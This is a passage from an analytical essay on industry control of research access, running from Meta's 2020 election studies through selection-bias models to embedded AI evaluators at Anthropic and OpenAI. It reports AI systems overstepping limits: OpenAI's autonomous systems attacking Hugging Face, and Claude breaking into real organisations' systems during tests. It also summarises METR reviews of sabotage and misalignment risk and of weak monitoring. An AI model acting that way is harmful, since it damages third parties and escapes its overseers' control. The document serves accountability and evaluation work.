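It is also unclear when each measure was in force. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 measures, drawing on a leaked memo that he helped write for the congressional committee on the Capitol attack. On 30 November, Facebook withdrew one measure against claims of voter fraud. It withdrew others in early December, then brought them back after the attack. The committee received a full list with dates but never published it.

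In their reply, the original authors stood by their conclusions. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different ranking might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta told the editor of *Science* it had been open about the measures. Wagner told the editor that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

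The authors are right that the random assignment remains valid, because it still shows how the two feeds differed during those months. The criticism weakens inferences from those months to Facebook's ordinary algorithm, which most readers would draw. It weakens the finding on polarisation less because, by Cunningham's account, participants answered the survey questions after about six weeks on average, when the drop in untrustworthy news had only just begun. The advertising experiment is also largely unaffected because it ended on 3 November. The researchers had planned to continue it into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political advertisements after election day.

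In both cases Meta changed its product in the middle of an experiment. It may have had good reasons, since it was trying to contain false claims about the election. But pre-registration bound only the researchers and did not require Meta to record its own changes. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did so. They could examine the question only because they had data from a separate agreement with Meta. Meta played no part in their study and did not review it.

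### Meta's reading of the results

When the first four papers appeared, Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, published his own summary, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He wrote that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization", or that they have meaningful effects on key political attitudes. He acknowledged that the questions were not fully settled.

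The word "alone" makes the first claim hard to dispute, and Hendrix and Barrett call it a straw man because no serious critic blames social media alone. The claim about meaningful effects goes further than the experiments can support, since they measured a few weeks of change. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the academics, later said the experiment in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks "cannot say one way or the other" whether social media causes polarisation over a decade. According to Just Security, his colleague Brendan Nyhan concluded more narrowly that some proposed remedies may be less promising than people had hoped. *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

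The agreement gave the academics control of their papers but not of Meta's statements about them. Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers were out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. Meta's researchers had agreed to keep the results from the rest of the company, so executives saw the first papers only a few weeks before publication. The project later relaxed this rule, partly because the remaining papers were taking so long.

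### Findings that age

Even a perfectly independent study of Facebook in 2020 describes a version of the product that no longer exists. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger admires the experiments but doubts that anyone can learn much from them about social media today. He points out that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, under pressure from TikTok, two years before the results for its older feed came out. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines a later change to Facebook that directly affects how much news people see.

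Scientists normally find out how far a result applies by repeating the study elsewhere. Munger argues that nobody can do this with the Meta study, because Meta is unlikely to cooperate on this scale again, and even if it did, the researchers would be studying a different system. The papers suggest that readers use the results to adjust their prior beliefs, but don't explain by how much. In the experiment on giving up Facebook, for instance, the estimated fall in support for Donald Trump just missed the threshold for significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Munger asks what different conclusion anyone could justifiably draw if it had just met the threshold.

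This argument proves less than it may seem to. Even after the product changes, a study of one feed can still refute a general claim, such as that any chronological feed will quickly calm people down. But most questions regulators ask are about the current version of the product.

Munger therefore asks whether the law should require such research. In a later article, *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?* (2025), he argues for proactive regulation because even the platforms don't understand their own effects. The law could, for example, compel companies to measure those effects regularly and publish the results. Meta already does a lot of internal research on similar questions, so it could probably repeat a measurement after a major change far sooner than a new partnership could. Outsiders would still need to check these reports, because the company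 would control the raw data and choose the measures.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot companies also change their products during a study. A new model or a stricter safety filter could alter every participant's experience halfway through a trial on loneliness, and random assignment would not help the researchers detect the change. A research agreement should therefore require the company to log such changes and share the log with its partners. If the contract included an inventory of the company's data, researchers would have to guess less about what to request. The parties could also set a date for publishing the pre-registered plans, whether or not the papers are ready.

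Experiments on individuals should work better for chatbots than for social media. What someone sees on Facebook depends on what their friends post and share, and changing one person's feed doesn't change their friends' feeds. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately, but not society-wide ones such as polarisation. The effects of a private conversation with a chatbot are closer to those individual outcomes, but they may still reach other people. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may leave a friend lonelier too, and a trial that surveys only users would miss this effect.

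Studies of chatbots could also be easier to repeat. Nobody can recreate Facebook's 2020 feed, which depended on what millions of people were posting at the time. A chatbot company could keep an old model and its settings available so that another team could run the same trial on new participants. The company would have to agree to this in advance, because it has little commercial reason to maintain a model it has replaced.

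Access to text will probably be harder to negotiate. Wagner found Meta more willing to share totals, such as how many people liked a misleading post, than to let researchers study what people had written. Researchers could learn a good deal about Facebook from such totals because much of what people do there is clicking and sharing. Chatbot users mostly write, often about things they would never post.

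## How the choice of partners and questions shapes the evidence

A chatbot company that is reluctant to share conversations may still agree to some studies. If it refuses the ones it expects to reflect badly on its product, the published research will make the product look safer than it is, even if every paper is correct. This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from which studies are done rather than how researchers do them. Wagner's phrase "independence by permission" described a single project, which isn't enough to detect a selection effect.

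### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to study 100 questions about a chatbot, and a sound study would find harm on 50 of them. The company can use its own data to predict each answer correctly 80% of the time, and it grants access only for questions where it expects no harm.

On the 50 questions where there is harm, the company wrongly expects none in 10 cases and lets those studies go ahead. On the other 50, it is right in 40 cases and allows those too. So 50 studies take place and 10 of them find harm, which is 20%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for the probability of harm, given that the company granted access:

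$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{access})=\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.8}=0.2$$

The true rate is 50%, although nobody altered a result and all 50 studies would give the same results if someone repeated them. The table shows what happens if the company behaves differently.

| How the company decides | Studies allowed | Allowed studies that find harm | Refused studies that would have found harm |
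|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts correctly 95% of the time | 50 | 5% | 95% |
| Predicts correctly 80% of the time | 50 | 20% | 80% |
| Predicts correctly 60% of the time | 50 | 40% | 60% |
| Guesses | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Predicts correctly 80% of the time, but allows half of the studies it expects to find harm | 75 | 40% | 80% |
| Predicts correctly 80% of the time, but also refuses half of the other studies to protect privacy | 25 | 20% | 60% |

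The bias is smaller when the company's predictions are weaker, but proportionally larger when harm is rare. If only 10 of the 100 questions would reveal harm and the company's predictions were 80% accurate, about 2.7% of the studies it allowed would find harm, so the published rate would be just over a quarter of the true rate.

Publishing the refusals would help readers a good deal. If readers know that the company turned down 50 of 100 requests and that 10 of the 50 approved studies revealed harm, they can work out that between 10 and 60 of the 100 questions would reveal harm, even without knowing how the company decided. If they also know that it refuses every request it expects to reveal harm, and that its predictions are right 80% of the time, they can calculate that the true figure is 50.

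Outsiders don't know how well real companies predict, but some companies clearly have relevant data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes internal Meta research on teenagers with body image issues. Content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what these teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for others. In a later project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, Meta agreed to give four research teams data about teenage users but barred them from requesting the content those users had seen. The teams therefore can't test the link that Meta's staff found. Protecting minors' privacy is an obvious reason for such a rule, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the only one.

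### Whether to read a refusal as bad news

Economists have an argument that this problem should solve itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but can't lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six" apples, buyers can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they can infer the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that matters.

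Applied to chatbots, the argument is that the company with the safest product would open its records to prove it. The next safest would then have to do the same, or the public would group it with the worst. This would continue until only the worst company had any reason to refuse. If this worked, nobody would need a legal right of access.

The argument that a company's refusal to disclose suggests it has something to hide depends on conditions that research access doesn't meet. Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can verify it, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Opening usage records takes engineers' time, exposes private messages and may give evidence to people who want to sue. A company with a harmless product could refuse for any of these reasons, and the public usually doesn't hear that anyone asked.

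In the last row of the table, the company also refuses some studies to protect privacy. These refusals are hard to tell apart from the others, so a refusal becomes a weaker sign of harm (60% instead of 80%), but the studies the company allows are as unrepresentative as before.

A company may also not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that the argument fails when the audience can't tell whether the silent party has the information. This gives companies a reason not to investigate. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers against gathering sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality headsets, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues recount. The employees also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

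In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer's scepticism can't make him disclose the rest. Similarly, a company with the staff to support only five studies a year can choose the five most flattering and truthfully say it lacks the capacity for more.

Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game of this kind, in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets almost no such feedback about refused studies, since nobody finds out what those studies would have shown.

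### Choosing people instead of questions

A company can bias a field by supporting researchers whose methods suit it, even without judging any particular question. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies turned to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he noticed potentially deadly side effects. The quick measure gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money.

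A large trial eventually showed that the drugs raised the risk of death to about 2.5 times the normal level, according to Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias*. Estimates of the number of people they killed run to tens of thousands. Morganroth held the same views before he worked with industry, so the companies had no need to corrupt him.

Holman and Bruner then simulated 20 scientists who test two treatments. The drug works 45% of the time and doing without it works 50%, but each scientist's method shifts the observed rates up or down. In each round, the scientists test whichever option they think is better, share results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each scientist starts with 50 to 100 tests per round. Industry gives 20 or 100 extra tests to anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and the replacement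 adopts a colleague's method and is more likely to copy a productive colleague.

Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option. The effect disappeared if everyone used the same method, since industry then had nobody to favour. Holman and Bruner also added a public funder that supported the most productive scientists. This made things worse, because industry's support had made many of those scientists productive. The public funder helped only when it ignored industry-funded tests.

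In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that industry in this model knows in advance which methods favour it. In their simulation of 100 scientists, industry has to learn this by trial and error, but it still prevents agreement on the truth in many runs. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds that a company can amplify the effect by publicising the favourable results that its choice of scientists produces.

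These simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in any real field. The effect could be stronger in deployment research, where access to data would take the place of money. In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists without industry support can still run their 50 to 100 tests, but a researcher without usage records can't study some questions at all. A chatbot company might favour researchers who run short trials and report averages, rather than those who follow heavy users for years. There is no sign yet that companies do this systematically, and OpenAI did look at its heaviest users.

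### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has the best data, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

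If half of independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. In the worked example, a company that predicted correctly 64% of the time would produce the same gap. But selection may not explain the whole gap. Sponsors can also compare their drug with too low a dose of a rival, or leave bad results unpublished. Part of the gap may also arise without any wrongdoing, because a company usually pays for a large trial only after earlier tests have gone well.

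The Cochrane reviewers found that the standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who gets the real treatment. Only four papers had usable data on harms, and the result was too uncertain to interpret.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues) is a later journal version based on the same search, which ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives newer figures for 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The size of the effect varies between fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a review of research on milk, juice and soft drinks, in which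 none of the 16 trials funded only by industry found an unfavourable effect, compared with 7 of the 19 others.

The figure of 1.27 shouldn't be applied to chatbots. It measures whether studies find that a product works, while deployment research often examines whether a product does harm, and the medical data on harm are the thinnest. The finding about quality checks is more likely to apply, because if companies choose which studies are done, readers could check every chatbot paper carefully and still miss the bias.

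### Evidence from social media

Social media research is closer to AI research, since Meta, Google and Microsoft work in both fields and academics depend on them for data in the same way. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some related journals. They searched public records for ties between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted employment, funding or a joint paper with company staff as a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period.

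At least one author had such a tie on 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any link to industry. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with a tie. The 49% is less striking than it seems because a single author with a tie is enough to count the whole paper. About 21% of authors had a tie, and if authors were grouped at random, roughly half of all three-author papers would include at least one author with a tie.

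Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues counted the years in which each author had funding from a company or worked with its staff, and found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had such ties. Holman and Bruner's model would predict this pattern, but companies may instead seek out researchers who are already prominent, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

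About a third of the academic editors who handled these papers also had ties to industry. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues estimate that 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with such ties. That estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who allowed journals to name them.

Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. The other three topics (mental health, political behaviour and social networks) were close to the average. This fits the worry that industry draws attention towards users and away from product design, although two topics out of five are weak evidence. The preprint didn't test whether papers with ties reach conclusions that favour the companies.

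Undisclosed ties are probably a smaller problem in the chatbot studies so far, because most of their authors openly work for the company. Bias in the choice of topics is harder to rule out. Strauss and colleagues' counts of neglected subjects are consistent with such a bias, but they don't show why those subjects have so few papers.

### Testing the remedies

Pre-registration holds researchers to their plans but does not correct for studies that never start. So if all 50 studies in the worked example were pre-registered, 20% would still find harm. Among the 409 highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

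Registered reports, which journals accept before the results are in, have a further weakness. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) point out that a company could analyse its data privately first and agree to the study only if it likes the answer. In the example, that would raise the company's accuracy to nearly 100%. Researchers can guard against this by studying data that don't exist yet when the company signs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would also require ethics approval for companies' own experiments on people, perhaps with registration, which would show how many are never published.

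Choosing researchers independently of the company addresses the mechanism in Holman and Bruner's model but not the one in the worked example. Facebook did not choose the researchers for Social Science One, but it had chosen the general topic. Independent choice can also be restricted. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the academics who led the Meta election study could pick their own team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One. A committee that rewards strong publication records would tend to pick people who have already had access, and so repeat the mistake of Holman and Bruner's public funder. The committee could avoid this by ignoring papers that relied on company data, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that funders could identify such papers when disclosure is so poor. In their simulation, funding scientists at random counteracted much of industry's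 influence. They suggest considering a lottery among proposals that have passed a quality check, though they want more modelling first.

With pooled funding, several companies pay into one fund and an independent body distributes the money. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) makes the related proposal that companies should fund organisations rather than named researchers, so that the money does less to advance individual careers. It matters who runs the fund. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) recounts how the tobacco industry's joint research council deliberately paid for many projects unrelated to the direct health effects of smoking. Researchers also often lack data rather than money. Those at Social Science One had their grants but still had to wait for Facebook's data.

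Publishing refusals is the only one of these remedies that would let readers estimate the bias. A useful log would list every request, including those the company granted only in part, with the decision and the reason for it. It would still miss questions that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. *The Grey Hoodie Project* describes the same pressure on scientists who needed tobacco money and had reason to adjust their questions. Companies with many awkward refusals would also be the least willing to publish a log voluntarily.

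### What a biased sample is still good for

Companies often have sound reasons to refuse a request, so it would be unfair to treat every refusal as an admission of wrongdoing. Some requests would expose users' private lives or take more staff time than the question justifies. Companies also don't always block research that could reflect badly on them. Pymetrics, for example, gave Bommasani and colleagues the data behind a damaging result.

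Some questions can't be answered without the company. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, cite a study of Waymo's driverless cars that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Public crash reports could not support that comparison because they don't include the distance driven. Lin and colleagues conclude that evidence from an operator can be valid, but its methods should be open and others should repeat the work where they can. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are much more critical of industry, but they don't want to end collaboration either.

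In the worked example, all 50 published results are true, including the 40 reassuring ones. But a reader who assumes that their 20% rate of harm also applies to the 50 studies the company refused will expect about 10 of those to find harm, when the real number is 40.

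## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices, with access to unreleased models, training records and some staff. These arrangements give outsiders more access than any earlier research partnership. None of the university teams that studied ChatGPT could test a model before its release or read OpenAI's internal safety documents. But the companies still choose the assessors, and the agreements focus on whether models behave dangerously during training and when the companies use them internally. They cover little of how chatbots affect the public.

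### The September pledges

In 2025 OpenAI limited what its outside testers could publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that researchers could publish freely about a model once it was on the market. Anything they learned by testing it before release was covered by a nondisclosure agreement or needed the company's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

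In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

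Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone the same access as an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

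### What each agreement allows

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what the six publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

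OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them published their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
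|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Amodei promised "ongoing" access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | Internal tools, close to an employee's access | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
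| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Right to describe the limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

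METR's work at OpenAI starts with the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. That gives METR more freedom to decide what to investigate than the pymetrics auditors had, and the largest run would be an odd choice if OpenAI wanted METR to find nothing. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring.

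Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's assessors at OpenAI have restricted contact with employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

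Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values these conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Without such help, academics in the Meta election study also had to know what to ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

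OpenAI can ask for delays as well as redactions. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it had already published principles for outside assessors in September that included time to fix a problem before publication. A delay is reasonable for an exploitable security flaw. For other findings, it mostly means that the public reads about a version that OpenAI has already changed.

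Publication has been quick at Anthropic so far. METR's staff finished an eleven-week assessment on 29 October and published it on 5 November, so the company's review can't have delayed publication by more than a week after the work ended. The pymetrics agreement allowed 30 days.

The pymetrics researchers had better terms than Apollo on disclosure. Their contract required the company to let them disclose enough about the data for a complete and accurate paper. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of evidence that supports a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. In exchange, Apollo can tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot, but it doesn't let readers check the conclusion.

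Transluce's right to report declined requests is perhaps the most useful of these terms, because it provides part of the record of refusals that outsiders would need to estimate a selection effect. The right covers only requests Transluce makes during its six weeks, so that record would leave out assessors whom OpenAI never invited.

### The dispute over publication

These terms followed hard negotiations. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But by mid-October, two people familiar with the talks had told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) also reports that two precautions were under discussion: company employees might watch the evaluators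 work, and evaluators at one company might have to stay away from its rivals.

The companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to a competitor, on purpose or by accident. This is a serious concern because the nonprofit METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could learn how each trains its models. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. A company may still prefer not to rely on another organisation's discipline. Having one of its own employees in the room would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would also discourage other employees from speaking frankly.

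Anthropic gives two further reasons for keeping information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic sees embedded evaluators as the answer, because they can read what the public can't and publish their conclusions.

This works well as long as the secrets and the evidence about risk are mostly separate. A person familiar with earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that the two can overlap, which can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, competitors want to know how much computing power is behind a new model, but that is also one of the first things an evaluator would want to know when judging how fast AI is advancing.

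METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that redactions can be modest. METR received the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, along with internal test data, answers to written questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions publicly, and METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power behind Claude Opus 4 and the differences between models, and METR agreed that Anthropic should keep those details private.

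The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The lists don't overlap perfectly, because METR found some issues later, but Anthropic fixed several of the problems METR raised. For its 2026 reviews, METR published both its original and its updated verdicts, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed as Anthropic revised its report. It did this in March for a report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and again in May (METR, 2026).

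### What evaluators learned from private evidence

METR's October 2026 review of another Anthropic report is a good test of whether private evidence makes a difference. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

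Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version might therefore have reached the same verdict on overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake becomes more serious as models improve, because limited capabilities will no longer be a reason for reassurance.

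Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. They started it before the new arrangement, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. So the evaluators learned something important about Anthropic's monitoring without embedded access, just by reading an unredacted document. A company could give such a document to several outside reviewers without hosting any of them.

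Anthropic's report also covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up this work significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

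The public wording was not false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But "not yet 2" could mean 1.3 or 1.97, and the difference matters to anyone deciding how urgently to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

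The third example concerns records that Anthropic had overlooked. In July the company announced that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests, because a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet. The company had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while collecting material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

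Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The fourth incident came to light without METR having to analyse anything, because the need to hand over complete records made the company look again. Researchers would not get this benefit from totals prepared in advance, such as Clio's.

### Access is not yet evidence

METR's main assessment of research at Anthropic involved far more access than the October review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time people worked on it between August and October, for a total of roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

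They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included other developers' models, the result was 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

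They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and called this substantially uncertain too.

Most of the evidence behind these judgements is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". People who fear that AI is advancing too fast have some reason to accept this explanation, but they are also the people who would most want to see the evidence.

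The 2025 review was about sabotage, where much of the case depends on test results and arguments. A study of how quickly a company improves its models has to use figures on computing power and research, which any competitor would like to have. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the contrast that Anthropic has become more secretive.

An evaluator can have a company laptop and still lack the data, time or methods to answer a question, a problem summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access, EconoTimes reports. By that standard, METR's assessment is valuable but incomplete. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Publishing it in full might not have settled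 the matter, but it would have let other specialists try to interpret it.

NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and prompted calls for new rules. The public accepted METR's conclusion without being able to check it, which makes METR's independence especially important.

### How independent are the evaluators?

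METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it used free tokens, the units in which companies charge for a model's output. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy that requires it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Transluce is accepting computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment.

Gyges still considers METR too close to Anthropic to check it. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

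The last of these objections is the hardest to answer. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision holds for the access but not for the authority behind it, because a bank can't remove its government supervisors for writing a report it dislikes. Proposals in the US Congress for government evaluators inside AI companies would narrow that gap. METR made a similar concession in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

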